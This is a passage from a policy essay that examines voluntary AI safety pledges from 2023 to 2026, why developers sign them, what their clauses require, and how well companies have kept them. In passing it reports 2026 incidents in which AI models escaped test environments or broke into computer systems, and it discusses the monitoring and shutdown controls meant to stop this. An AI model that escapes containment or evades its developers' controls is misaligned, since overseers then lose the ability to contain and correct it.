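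The FTC is now investigating AI developers. Walker (2026), in *AI safety fears put OpenAI and Anthropic in the FTC's crosshairs*, reported the inquiry on 30 September, the day after the White House accord, and linked it to security incidents that the companies had not previously disclosed. Curi (2026), in *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents*, broke the news of the agency's demands for Axios. CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026) placed the demands in the context of growing public concern about the most advanced models. According to Bot Mutiny's summary of the Axios report, *FTC Subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic, Axios Reports* (2026), the agency sent the demands on 14 October, and each runs to more than 50 pages. An unnamed source told Axios that the FTC wants documents about security incidents and safeguards,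 along with marketing materials and privacy policies. The agency also planned to make senior executives testify, and later that month it demanded testimony from Anthropic's executives.

With those documents, investigators could compare what the companies told customers about safety with what they knew and did. The demands are a way to gather evidence, not accusations of deception. A case built on a pledge would also be harder to make than one about a privacy policy. A company publishes its privacy policy for its users but signs a pledge to a president or a summit, and the FTC would have to show that the promise was likely to influence customers. Vague promises are hard to call false. A company can also announce that it is changing its policy from now on, which may embarrass it but seldom deceives anyone.

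The demands went to two companies that have signed every major pledge and disclosed their own testing incidents. They may have been chosen only because they are very large and have many customers. But other developers could conclude that it is safer to promise little and report less. The FTC could counter that by also pursuing companies that hide incidents.

### Whether pledges hold back the law

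A promise that can lead to a law can also give legislators a reason to wait. Hafner-Burton and Tsutsui warn that a government can gain a reputation for respecting human rights by ratifying a treaty, which makes it harder for others to press for more. Hafner-Burton, Tsutsui and Meyer observe in *International Human Rights Law and the Politics of Legitimation* that governments with very poor human rights records sign and ratify treaties at about the same rate as those with good ones. The chemical industry's Responsible Care programme could similarly have persuaded people that pollution was under control.

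Companies' signatures may prevent laws even if that is not why they signed. In August 2025, while California was considering SB 53, OpenAI wrote to Governor Newsom proposing that the state treat developers as compliant if they had signed the EU's code or a safety agreement with a federal agency. If he had agreed, signing a voluntary text would have replaced a duty under state law. Newsom signed SB 53 the following month.

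Events in Washington fit the objection better. Three months after the White House pledges of July 2023, President Joe Biden ordered developers of the largest models to report their safety tests to the government. Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office, in January 2025. In September 2026 the White House returned to voluntary promises. Biden was able to make rules despite the 2023 pledges, but the pledges did not protect those rules from the next president. Trump had campaigned against the order, so the reversal is hard to blame on the pledges.

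The pledges may do more to limit what laws require than to stop laws from passing. California's legislature voted for outside audits in 2024 but left them out of SB 53. In 2026, the White House accord included a promise of such audits. Legislators could copy that promise into a statute, as California did with the frameworks, or they could decide that a requirement is unnecessary because the six companies have already agreed to hire auditors.

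## The case that motives other than status explain the pledges

If legislators may drop a requirement because companies have already promised to meet it, companies have a reason other than prestige to promise. Observers once had the same suspicion about polluters. In *Green Firms Bearing Gifts*, the economist Thomas Lyon wrote that the sudden turn to voluntary environmental protection seemed "strange, if not downright suspicious", but he also mentioned an innocent explanation, that cutting pollution may also cut costs.

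AI pledges have at least six explanations that do not depend on status. If only one of them were true, this is roughly what an observer should see:

| Motive | When companies sign | What they sign | Who stays out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heading off a law | While legislators are preparing one | Enough to make a law seem unnecessary | Companies that expect no law, or that let others' signatures do the work |
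| Raising rivals' costs | When smaller rivals are catching up | Procedures that need a large staff, and support for making them compulsory | Smaller developers |
| Reassuring customers, insurers and investors | Before a share sale or after an accident | Controls and audits of a familiar kind | Companies with a settled reputation and other income |
| Pleasing a government | When the government asks | The host's vocabulary and priorities | Companies that depend more on another government |
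| Recruiting staff | When researchers are leaving or protesting | Details about testing, research and dissent | Companies that compete on pay alone |
| Sincere belief, limited by a race | When rivals will sign too | Duties that fall on everyone alike | Companies that doubt the danger, or doubt their rivals |

### Heading off a law

Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett (2000), in *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare*, assume that the public must organise and lobby to get a law. People will do so only if the law would improve enough on what companies already do to justify the effort. Companies can therefore prevent a law by making some improvements themselves.

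Suppose a strict safety law would be worth 50 to the public, and a campaign sure to win it would cost 30. If companies do nothing, the public campaigns and ends up 20 better off. If companies voluntarily provide safety worth 21, the law would add only 29, which is less than the campaign would cost, so the public doesn't campaign. The companies have given up much less than the law would have taken, and the public is 21 better off instead of 20.

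This good result depends on the public being able to check what the pledge delivers. If people believe the pledge is worth 21 and it delivers 5, they have lost 15 by not campaigning. Maxwell and his colleagues found that companies cut their releases of toxic chemicals when the threat of regulation rose, which they measured by the membership of conservation groups. But American plants have to report those releases, and nobody publishes comparable figures for how carefully AI developers test their models.

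People seem to ask for less regulation when companies act voluntarily. *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?* (Malhotra, Monin and Tomz, 2018) reports experiments in which fairly modest voluntary environmental programmes dissuaded voters, activists and government officials from seeking much stricter rules. The effect was strongest when every company in the industry joined. So a developer that signs a pledge to head off a law should want its competitors to sign too, while one that signs to stand out should not.

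The timing of the White House accord only partly fits this explanation. The threat of a law was real in mid-September 2026. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) described a draft that would have imposed a duty of care on AI companies and allowed the government to stop unsafe releases. A day later, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026) reported that Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal were pressing for a vote on their own bill.

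By the morning of the accord, however, the Senate negotiations had stalled, and it was unclear whether senators could even introduce a joint bill before the November midterms, according to *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026). Two days after the signing, Belmore (2026) reported in *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection* that a Republican had blocked Senator Mark Warner's bill too.

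The accord therefore did not cause the talks to stall. The companies may have decided to attend while a law still looked likely, or they may have worried about the next Congress. They also signed a text with the sentence "Over time, it may make sense to codify these steps", which is odd if the aim is to prevent legislation, although "over time" sets no date. The Senate draft would have overridden state laws such as California's, which some companies might have welcomed, so it was not purely a threat.

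### Rules that rivals find harder to follow

A large company can gain from an expensive rule if the rule hurts smaller competitors more. Economists call this raising rivals' costs. Chen (2026), in *White House AI Accord Raises Monopoly Fears*, accuses the biggest AI laboratories of this, since they can absorb compliance costs that smaller ones cannot. But the fact that they would benefit is only weak evidence that they planned it.

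A voluntary pledge places no burden on a company that doesn't sign it. It can burden rivals only after a further step, such as a law that extends it to everyone or customers coming to insist on it. Smaller developers were worried about this kind of customer pressure in August 2026. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* (Nolan, 2026) describes a voluntary framework under which developers may hand a new model to the government for up to 30 days before release. The framework apparently leaves out open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Some people in the industry feared that customers would then prefer "government-approved" closed models. Others thought the omission would help companies trying to catch up, since they would face fewer obstacles.

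California offers a better test. A company that wants to prevent a law should oppose one modelled on its own pledge, while a company that wants to burden its rivals should ask for one. In August 2025, OpenAI wrote to Governor Newsom proposing that signing a voluntary text should count as compliance, which looks like an attempt to limit the law. Anthropic supported the bill, but the law is a poor way to burden smaller competitors, because it doesn't require smaller developers to publish a safety framework.

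### Investors, staff and the president

Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026) reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* that the companies signing the accord promise "robust internal controls", an independent external auditor, and a board committee to evaluate the auditors' reports. Since 2002 American law has required listed companies to do much the same for their financial accounts.

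The timing also fits this explanation. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares, and OpenAI was raising private money at a valuation of roughly $1.4 trillion, by Basu's account. But Google, Meta and Nvidia signed the same text, and investors had been buying their shares for years. An insurer would probably want to read the auditor's findings rather than just know that an auditor exists, but the accord sends the findings to each company's own board.

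The evidence that developers sign to attract or keep staff is weaker. Developers do lose senior staff. In August 2026 Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, left with three senior researchers to found a company that will automate scientific experiments, but Nolan does not connect their departure with safety. A company that signed mainly to please its researchers would have to be more careful to keep its pledge than one that signed to please the public, because the researchers can see whether it runs the tests.

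There is much better evidence that the companies wanted to please the government. The accord is named after "Super Intelligence", a term that Trump ordered federal agencies that same day to adopt, and a text written for scientists or customers would be very unlikely to use it. Five of the six signatories had also signed President Biden's voluntary commitments in 2023. Four signed in July and Nvidia signed in September, according to Akin Gump's *White House Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional AI Companies* (2023). The sixth, xAI, had only just launched at the time.

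The same companies made promises to two presidents with opposite views on regulation. A company might do this to stay on good terms with whoever was in power, or because it cared about safety and accepted whatever text was on offer. Amodei's remark that the accord was only "a start" is slight evidence against flattery as Anthropic's motive. Basu calls Amodei a bogeyman of Trump's movement, so Anthropic had more to gain than the others from unqualified praise.

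### Belief held back by a race

After the White House meeting, Amodei told reporters that "the technology has very real risks" and that the way to address them was still under discussion. Chen reports that Altman, Hassabis and Elon Musk, the founder of xAI, had endorsed Amodei's call to slow down. Their companies went on building more capable models.

A race could produce this apparent hypocrisy even among people who mean what they say. In the earlier example of two developers, if releasing a model alone was profitable enough, each did better by releasing, regardless of what the other did. Both could still sincerely prefer a world in which everyone tested for a month.

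Developers tend to say that if they stopped, a less careful company would take the lead. This argument is also convenient for a company that has no wish to slow down. Any one of the six signatories might be right, but they cannot all be more careful than the other five, so some must be overestimating how careful they are.

One way to tell whether competition really constrains a company or is only an excuse is to see what the company does when somebody offers to remove the constraint. A company that would slow down if its rivals did should welcome a rule that applies to all of them, including checks on itself. One that uses the race as an excuse will favour slowing down in general but find fault with each particular proposal, and will neglect precautions that would not set it back against its rivals, such as reporting its accidents.

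A company might support a general rule because it cares about safety or because it hopes to raise its rivals' costs. These motives lead to different conduct only when the rule falls hardest on the company that supports it. Anthropic's support for the California bill is slight evidence of sincerity, because the bill exempted its smaller competitors from the main duty, but Anthropic was already publishing a framework.

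Trump told reporters that the companies would be "policing each other", according to *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards* (Scribner, Mills and Curi, 2026). Policing each other would help a sincere company a good deal, since each could hold back once it saw the others doing so. But rivals learn very little when each company hires its own auditor and the reports go to its own board.

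An American law also could not end the race with developers in China. Trump cancelled an earlier executive order on AI in May 2026, saying he did not want to get in the way of the American lead over China, according to Newsday. So even a company that lobbied hard for regulation at home would still face part of the constraint.

### Whether outsiders should judge motives at all

The philosophers Tosi and Warmke (2017), in *Moral grandstanding*, raise a similar question about ordinary moral talk, which is whether people are doing good with it or trying to convince others that they are good. On their account, people grandstand when they say something in public largely because they want others to be impressed by their moral qualities. Fanciullo and Hill, in *What's Wrong With Virtue Signaling?*, adopt Tosi and Warmke's test for whether this desire is strong enough, which is whether the speaker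 would be disappointed to learn that nobody thought better of them. Tosi and Warmke believe that grandstanding is usually bad because it makes listeners cynical about moral claims, wears out their capacity for outrage, and drives groups to extremes as each speaker tries to outdo the last.

The disappointment test does not work well on companies. A developer that signed to reassure investors or placate a president would also be disappointed if nobody thought it responsible, because it needs that good opinion to get something else. The test shows that a company wants people to think well of it, which hardly anyone disputes, but not why.

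Grandstanders can be sincere. Fanciullo and Hill distinguish "whole-hearted" grandstanders, who believe in the cause, from "half-hearted" ones, who are indifferent to it, and "cold-hearted" ones, who reject it. Wolfe's socialites, with their double-track thinking, were whole-hearted. All three kinds would sign the same pledge, but the whole-hearted are more likely to act on it afterwards, and the half-hearted will probably do nothing more if it requires sacrifice.

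The philosopher Neil Levy defended virtue signalling, the popular name for much the same behaviour, in a 2021 article that Fanciullo and Hill set out to answer. He argued that when many people confidently express a moral view, they give others good evidence that the view is reliable. He also thought that signalling helps people find partners they can trust, because anyone who takes a public position invites blame for acting against it. He denied that signallers are hypocrites. Fasting may show other believers that a person is committed, but that does not mean the person fasts in order to show it.

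Levy's point about blame applies well to pledges because it resembles Fearon's idea of tying hands. Levy's point about numbers applies to endorsements such as the 2023 statement on extinction risk, which hundreds of people signed. Fanciullo and Hill reply that the benefits come from norm signalling, their term for any expression of commitment to a norm, which people can make without wanting admiration. When people want admiration, their words are worse evidence, because they might have said the same thing without having thought about it.

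Whether signers decided separately matters a great deal when many people sign. Suppose an expert is one and a half times as likely to sign a warning if the danger is real as if it is not. Ten signatures from experts who decided separately should multiply a reader's odds that the danger is real by about 58. If nine of the experts signed because the first one had, the ten signatures are no more evidence than one, and the odds should rise by only half.

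In *Moral Grandstanding and the Norms of Moral Discourse*, Flowerree and Satta accept that grandstanding may be common but doubt that people can identify particular cases. Listeners cannot see a speaker's motives, and grandstanders usually sound like everyone else. People also judge opponents more harshly than allies. Flowerree and Satta therefore recommend generally avoiding the accusation and responding to what the speaker said. Tosi and Warmke, who are more confident about spotting grandstanders, also warn against using the charge as a "cudgel".

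Flowerree and Satta set aside politicians, whose public speech raises its own complications, and company pledges probably belong in the same category. Companies also leave records, so if the FTC obtains what executives wrote to each other before they signed, it will know more about their motives than anyone can learn about a stranger on social media.

The advice to respond to the content is sound for an endorsement, because a signatory's motives do not affect whether a warning is correct. Motives do matter for a pledge, because a company's reason for making a promise about its future conduct affects how likely it is to keep it. A company that signed to head off a bill has less reason to comply once the bill is dead. Outsiders can often work out such incentives without knowing what anyone felt.

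### What status adds to the other explanations

If status also matters, companies should care about the occasion, the other guests and the publicity, beyond what the text does for their business. Events in 2026 give this idea mixed support. According to Newsday, several companies had planned to send executives to the signing of the executive order on 21 May, even though it was the president's order. Trump cancelled the event and signed a narrower version on 2 June without a ceremony. This version did not compel developers to share information about their latest models, as Axios' *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order* (2026) pointed out.

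The companies cooperated anyway, and on 4 August they agreed at the White House to the framework for government review, which the administration kept private. On 9 September campaigners were still asking Trump to publish it, in the *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation. Nolan reports that a company's own employees may have only limited access to a model during the review. The framework was probably more demanding than the one-page accord that the companies signed in front of the press eight weeks later.

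Wolfe's reasoning about gifts to the NAACP implies that prestige cannot be the main reason for an agreement that the public was not allowed to read. The companies may have been sincere, or they may have wanted the government's goodwill or an official endorsement of their models. Altman gave his keynote on 29 September and left the signing to Brockman, which also suggests that prestige was not decisive for OpenAI.

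The Paris Call, which came six weeks after the accord, is easier to explain by status. The EU's AI Act was already law, so the signatories could not have been trying to prevent it. The American government did not sign. The companies that signed appeared alongside heads of government in support of an admired cause. They may also have hoped to please European customers and the officials who enforce the act.

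A company's motive for signing should also affect when it loses interest. If companies signed to head off a law, their interest should fade once the law passes or plainly fails. If they signed to please a president, it should fade when the president's priorities change. If they signed for prestige, it should fade when the people they want to impress move on to another subject, even if the law, the president and the danger stay the same. In September 2026 public alarm made safety more admired and legislation more likely at the same time, so evidence from that month alone is not enough to separate these motives.

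As a rule of thumb, Levy (2023), in *Intellectual Virtue Signaling*, suspects people of advertising their intellect for status when they have no relevant expertise and rush to offer opinions on a subject as soon as it becomes fashionable. Developers do have relevant expertise, so the rule does not fit them exactly, but timing is still a useful clue. A developer that paid for outside tests before the subject was in the news, and still pays for them after reporters have stopped asking, is probably not doing it for the prestige.

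## What the pledge texts oblige signatories to do

A company's motive for signing a pledge matters less when the text leaves the company little choice. A company that signed only to please a president, but promised to hire an auditor by a fixed day and to let somebody check, would still have to hire the auditor. The 2023 statement on extinction risk contains no promises, so this section closely examines the other four texts: the White House commitments of July 2023, the Seoul commitments of May 2024, the White House accord and the Paris Call.

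For each clause, it helps to ask whether it names:

- an act that an outsider could recognise
- a date
- a threshold, meaning a level of danger at which the company must do something
- a person or body that checks
- a consequence for breaking the promise

No clause in any of the four texts names a penalty, so the table covers only the other four questions.

| Text | What signatories promise | Recognisable act? | Date | Threshold | Checker |
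|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Washington, 2023 | Test models for dangers, with outside experts | Yes | Each major release | None | None |
| | Share information on dangers and join a forum on standards | Only the forum | None | None | None |
| | Protect unreleased models from theft | No, only "invest in" security | None | None | None |
| | Reward outsiders who report flaws | Yes | None | None | None |
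| | Help users recognise AI-made sound and images | Yes | None | None | None |
| | Publish each model's capabilities and limits | Yes | Each significant release | None | Readers |
| | Prioritise research on social risks, and build AI for great challenges | No | None | None | None |
| Seoul, 2024 | Publish a safety framework | Yes | February 2025 | The company's own | Readers |
| | Assess risks | Yes | Before deployment | The company's own | Outside evaluators, "as appropriate" |
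| | Define intolerable risk | Yes | With the framework | The company's own | Governments advise, "as appropriate" |
| | Withhold a model whose risks stay above the threshold | Yes | When it happens | The company's own | None |
| | Assign staff and resources | Partly | None | None | None |
| | Report on all of this | Yes | None | None | Public and governments, with exceptions |
| Accord, 2026 | Run internal controls on models | Yes | Plan by 31 December 2026, minimum standards by 31 January 2027 | None | Internal team |
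| | Form that internal team | Yes | 31 December 2026 | None | Board committee |
| | Hire an external auditor | Yes | 31 December 2026 | None | Board committee |
| | Have a board committee review compliance | Yes | "Aim" for 31 January 2027 | None | None |
| | Meet regularly to agree standards | Partly | None | None | None |
| Paris, 2026 | Build a common framework for evaluating models | Partly | None | None | None |
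| | Publish non-sensitive test results in a shared format | Yes | None | None | Readers |
| | Comply with national safety standards | Yes, where standards exist | None | The authorities' | Authorities and outside evaluators |
| | Disclose capabilities, limits and known risks | Yes | None | None | Readers |
| | Support outside evaluation | Only "where appropriate" | None | None | Outside evaluators |
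| | Be able to shut models down | Yes | None | None | None |
| | Work on a governance structure | Partly | None | None | Unspecified "independent oversight" |
| | Share information on serious incidents | Partly | None | None | None |

"None" in the last column means that the signatories appointed nobody to check. A journalist or the Federal Trade Commission could still do so.

### The White House commitments of July 2023

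The most important limit on the 2023 commitments is in the preamble, which restricts the commitments about particular models to generative models more powerful overall than "the current industry frontier". Its examples of that frontier include GPT-4 and Claude 2, so on the day of the signing these commitments covered no model on the market. Which later models they cover depends on what "current" means. If it means July 2023, they cover most important models released since then. If the frontier moves as models improve, a company that stays slightly behind the leader never has to test its models under these commitments.

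Signatories promised outright to test models and publish reports on them, but only to "work toward" sharing information and to "invest in" security. A company that spent any money on security could say it had invested in it.

Some of this was already normal practice at the most careful companies. Before OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, it had more than 50 outside experts probe the model and published a long account of the dangers they found. The clauses on testing and reporting mostly described what OpenAI had already done. The clause on rewards for reporting flaws went further, because the company's existing scheme paid for ordinary software bugs and excluded harmful answers from the model. The clause on a forum also called for something new, and four of the signatories founded one five days after the pledge.

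The signatories said they intended the commitments to last until regulations covering substantially the same issues came into force. A company that wanted to drop a clause could therefore argue that the EU's AI Act or California's law had already replaced it, at least in those places.

### The Seoul commitments

Each of the sixteen companies that signed in Seoul promised to publish a framework defining the level of severe risk it considered intolerable, explaining how it would keep its models below that level, and describing what it would do if it could not. "In the extreme", they promised not to develop or deploy the model at all. None of the other texts includes a promise by companies to give up a product.

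Each company sets its own threshold, measures the danger of its own models and decides whether its safeguards are good enough. One company could draw the line at a model that gives a novice meaningful help with a biological weapon, and another at a model that lets a novice build one unaided. The same model could exceed the first threshold but not the second, and both companies would be keeping their pledges.

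The phrase "as appropriate" qualifies the commitments to use outside evaluators, to assess risks before and during training, and to take government advice on thresholds. Signatories must also explain how outsiders take part in assessing risks, "if at all", so a company can comply by saying that they take no part. A company may withhold information from the public if publishing it would increase the risk, or would reveal commercial secrets out of proportion to the benefit to society. It may also change its approach if it publicly gives its reasons.

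Of the four texts, the Seoul commitments probably required the most new work from the typical signatory, but very little from the three developers best known for their safety policies, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Those three already had frameworks when the summit opened, and Anthropic's and OpenAI's already described conditions under which they would hold a model back. The other signatories, including the South Korean companies Samsung and Naver and the Chinese developer Zhipu AI, had to start more or less from nothing. The signatories also reaffirmed the promises of July 2023 as "current best practices", which extended those promises to seven companies that had not signed in Washington.

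### The White House accord

One of the companies covered by the accord wrote it. According to *How Zuckerberg shaped Trump's AI industry pledge* (Gold, 2026), Mark Zuckerberg of Meta began thinking about a pact during a state dinner the week before the signing. He reportedly pitched the idea at that dinner, held for the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, and then drafted the text (Stan, 2026, *'This is a start'*). Industries often write their own codes, as chemical companies did with Responsible Care, but a drafter who needs competitors' signatures within days will tend to leave out anything one of them would refuse. Zuckerberg came close to saying so when he described the result as a start and "an accord that the whole industry could come to" (The Hitavada, 2026, *Tech giants vow to safeguard 'super intelligence'*).

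Trump hosted the executives for lunch at the White House on 29 September, with House Speaker Mike Johnson present. Sundar Pichai signed for Google, Amodei for Anthropic, Zuckerberg for Meta, Brockman for OpenAI, Musk for xAI and Huang for Nvidia. Trump also signed, and that evening he posted the accord on his social media site, as one page of text and one of signatures. He called it "morally binding", compared it to a constitution and, as quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Donald Trump, tech moguls, release AI deal following White House luncheon*, boasted that "the biggest people in the world signed that".

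Microsoft and Amazon attended but did not sign, as Stan also reported. Neither company objects to pledges in general, since both signed pledges in 2023 and in Seoul, and Microsoft signed another in Paris six weeks later. They may have disliked something in the text, or their lawyers may have wanted more than a few days to read it. Refusing can be more informative than signing when nearly everybody signs, but two of the eight large companies known to have been in the room declined, and both still had lunch with the president.

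The signatories agreed to four layers of control, which Mascellino describes most fully:

- **Internal controls** monitor a model's capabilities and its alignment (whether it behaves as its developers intend) during training and after release. They cover cyber, biological and chemical dangers, and companies should make sure that their models do not break into computer systems.
- **An internal team** checks that the controls work and that staff fix the problems they find.
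- **An independent external auditor or evaluator** assesses whether the controls are working.
- **An independent committee of the board** receives reports from all of these people and makes sure that the company acts on them.

Almost all the promises here concern procedure, except the one about models breaking into computer systems, which concerns results. An outsider could also catch a company violating that promise most easily, because the owner of the affected system might notice. Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI had all disclosed incidents of roughly this kind before they signed.

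The words "or evaluator" weaken the clause on outside checks. An evaluator usually tests a model, while an auditor examines whether the company does what it claims. Developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic had worked with outside evaluators since 2023, so they could have claimed to satisfy much of this clause on the day they signed. OpenAI already had the board committee too, since it made its safety and security committee independent of management in September 2024. Similarly, Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework* reported in August 2026 that the administration's earlier voluntary framework for government reviews would probably mirror evaluations already under way.

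The accord means more new work for companies that had less of this in place, perhaps including Nvidia, which mainly makes chips, and xAI. Having an outside auditor check the controls rather than the models would be new for most of the six.

Amodei said the accord was only "a start", but this is weaker evidence of his independence from the White House because Zuckerberg, who had drafted the text, used the same phrase to defend it. The two men presumably disagree about what should come next, since Amodei said that how to address the risks was "still under discussion", while Zuckerberg spoke of giving the public and customers confidence in the technology.

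### The deadlines of 3 December 2026

At first the accord had no dates. Rugaber and colleagues reported that Trump had said about ten people would "watch over the whole enterprise". He soon set up a task force, which the government calls the Super Intelligence Force. It formally adopted its charter in October (Gold, 2026, *White House’s AI task force gets to work*). Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs it. One of its vice-chairs is Andrew Ferguson, whom Trump made chairman of the Federal Trade Commission in 2025.

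On 3 December members of the task force met the six companies, with SpaceX now representing xAI, which it owns. The White House then published a timetable, which Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, carried by The Jerusalem Post. Each company is to have its own safety team, and an outside auditor under contract, by 31 December 2026. The companies are also to announce by then how they will put the technical controls in place. They "committed" to have minimum internal standards for those controls by 31 January 2027, and "will aim" to have a board committee meet by then to review compliance.

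The change of verb means that a company whose committee has not met by the end of January has missed a target without breaking a promise. Oddly, the auditors arrive a month before the companies must have any standards for their controls, so at first they may have little to audit against. The companies will write those standards themselves, so a company that expects to struggle with a demanding standard can write an easy one.

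There is no deadline for finishing an audit, as Stan pointed out, and the pledges remain voluntary. A company could therefore meet every deadline in the timetable before an auditor had finished examining a single control. Still, the timetable is an improvement on the September text. The published wording no longer includes the word "evaluator", and a company that has hired nobody by January will struggle to hide that from a task force that meets with it regularly.

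### The Paris Call

The Dutch government published a list of signatories on 10 November 2026. It consists of the leaders of nine governments (Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom) and nine companies (Anthropic, Black Forest Labs, Cohere, Domyn, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and Synthesia).

The wording on outside evaluation is the best example of how qualifiers work. In one passage, all signatories commit to "strict compliance with rigorous safety standards" that national authorities have set or recognised, with oversight by those authorities and independent evaluation by third parties. A few lines later, developers promise to support evaluation by independent experts "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk", and again "as appropriate and consistent with existing practices and arrangements". In a dispute,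 a developer would surely cite the narrower passage, because it is written specifically for developers. Under that passage, a developer whose existing practice is to exclude outside evaluators can continue to do so.

Even the stronger passage adds little for most of the companies. The United States has no general federal safety standards for advanced models, so an American developer would have almost nothing to comply with at home. In the EU, the AI Act binds developers whether or not they promise to obey it. The passage could matter more in countries such as Canada and Britain, if they adopt standards without the power to enforce them.

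The promise on shutdown is firmer. Developers commit to "implement fail-safe mechanisms to shut down model operations within their control", and this covers training and internal use as well as products on sale. That matters because the models in the 2026 incidents escaped from test environments, before or outside any public release. The voluntary promise is close to the full shutdown capability that California's legislators tried to require in 2024, in the bill that Newsom vetoed.

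But developers did not promise to use the mechanism in any particular circumstances. Nor did they settle how quickly it must work, who may give the order, or whether anyone must test it. These details matter because any company can switch off its own servers eventually. The examples in brackets also include "restrictions", so a company might satisfy the clause with something well short of a shutdown. The words "within their control" exclude models that other people have already downloaded. This is reasonable, since a developer cannot recall them, but it means the promise has less effect on Mistral AI and Black Forest Labs, which have released models for anyone to download.

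The Paris Call's provisions on incidents demand less of Anthropic and OpenAI than the law already does. Signatories "are committed" to early warning systems, but they only "recognize the value" of strengthening existing arrangements and of "exploring whether a cooperation mechanism would help". California requires large developers to report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, and the EU requires developers of the most powerful models to report serious incidents.

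The agreement to publish evaluation results in a standard format in a public repository might be the most useful addition. Each developer currently reports its tests in its own way, so outsiders struggle to compare the results. However, signatories need to publish only "non-sensitive" findings, and the text does not specify who decides what is sensitive.

President Emmanuel Macron made the commitments sound firmer than they were in the text. In a post that Stanciuc reproduced, he wrote that everyone had made commitments on independent and public evaluation of the most advanced models, on sharing alerts after serious incidents, and on making developers more responsible. His post omitted the text's condition that the evaluations would happen "where appropriate".

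CeSIA is right that the Paris Call lacks teeth, but so do the other three texts. A more specific fault is that it sets no shared risk limits. The Seoul signatories at least had to choose their own limits, a duty the Paris signatories did not repeat even though they named the Seoul commitments among the foundations of their text. Defenders of the Paris Call can answer that companies and governments cannot agree on a limit until they agree on how to measure the danger, and that the signatories promised to build a common method of evaluation. This is a reasonable defence for a first meeting, but it would be more convincing if the signatories had set a date for the method, as the Seoul signatories did for their frameworks.

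Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House accord but not the Paris Call. In July 2025, Meta refused to sign the EU's code of practice, saying it created legal uncertainty and included measures that went beyond the AI Act. Meta might have had similar objections to the Paris Call's promise of "strict compliance" under national authorities. But Google signed the EU's code, which is more detailed and closer to law than the Paris Call, so such objections can hardly explain why Google didn't sign the Call.

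The American government's absence is easier to understand. Six weeks earlier it had chosen to let developers police themselves, and signing in Paris would have meant endorsing their oversight by national authorities. Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI signed anyway, which suggests that the government's absence did not oblige American companies to stay away.

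## Whether developers have kept their pledges

Most clauses in the pledges give no date or threshold and name no one to check compliance, so anyone judging whether a company kept its word must first decide what counts as keeping it. Researchers have done this for the 2023 White House commitments and for the safety frameworks that followed the Seoul summit. Journalists have followed a few promises that became expensive to keep.

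### Scoring the White House commitments

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, assessed all 16 companies that signed: seven in July 2023, eight that September, and Apple in July 2024. They divided the eight commitments into 30 indicators, each based on a phrase quoted from them, and scored each company 1 or 0 on every indicator.

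A company could earn a point only with evidence it had published itself. For example, signatories promised to empower their trust and safety teams, the staff who deal with harmful uses of a product. A company earned that point if it publicly identified such a team and its documents indicated that the team had adequate resources or the authority to act on risks. Only Google and Inflection earned it. The researchers did not count press reports, leaks or anything published after 31 December 2024.

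Two of the researchers separately scored all 480 combinations of company and indicator. They agreed on 363 (76%). The paper calls this substantial agreement, although two people guessing at random would have agreed about half the time. The whole team then discussed the other 117 and settled on a score for each. Much of the disagreement came from the wording of the commitments, which doesn't specify how much testing or research is enough.

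The average score was 52%. OpenAI came first with 83%, or 25 of the 30 points, followed by Anthropic (80%), Google (77%), Microsoft (73%), and Amazon and Meta (67% each). Apple came last with 13%. Scores differed just as widely between commitments:

| Commitment | Average score | Companies with no points |
|---|---|---|
| Help users recognise AI-made sound and images | 92% | 1 |
| Publish each model's capabilities and limits | 64% | 0 |
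| Prioritise research on social risks | 55% | 0 |
| Share information on dangers | 53% | 0 |
| Test models for dangers | 35% | 6 |
| Build AI for great challenges | 35% | 5 |
| Reward outsiders who report flaws | 34% | 8 |
| Protect unreleased models from theft | 17% | 11 |

The figures in the last row come from the paper's abstract. The full table gives 23% for protection against theft, with all three available points going to Palantir, which sells data-analysis software. If Palantir had none, the result would be the lower figure in the abstract.

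The highest and lowest scores in the table need careful reading. Half of the companies make no audio or image models, and most of those automatically got the points for labelling such material. The eight that do make them averaged 84%. Silence about defences against theft is easier to excuse than silence on other pledges, because describing them in detail may help thieves. But Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI each published enough to earn two of the three points, so the others could probably have disclosed something too.

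Companies could score 0 on a promise they had kept in private, because only one of the eight commitments required them to publish anything. The 52% average therefore does not show that they broke half their promises. The researchers were generous in other respects, giving the full point for a constructive step even if the company worked against the same promise elsewhere. Meta got the point for protecting children because it works with two child-protection organisations, although Wang and colleagues note that encryption on its platforms prevents anyone from detecting child sexual exploitation there.

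The scores also don't show whether signing changed anything. King and Lenox could compare members of Responsible Care with chemical companies outside it, but Wang and colleagues scored no company that had refused to sign and did not score the signatories for the period before they signed. All 16 companies earned the point for reporting what their models can do, which any company with a model to sell would do anyway. The companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69%, and those that signed that September averaged 45%. The researchers suspect that the July group's business already fitted the commitments better, which seems right, since both groups had more than 15 months to publish something.

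The indicators don't measure how well a company did what it promised. A year after the first signing, Transformer repeated a whistleblower's account, first published in the Washington Post, that OpenAI had rushed its internal tests of GPT-4o into a single week and planned the launch party before knowing whether the model was safe. Wang and colleagues gave OpenAI all three points for testing. Both accounts can be accurate, because a company earns the points by testing, whether or not it would have let a bad result delay the launch.

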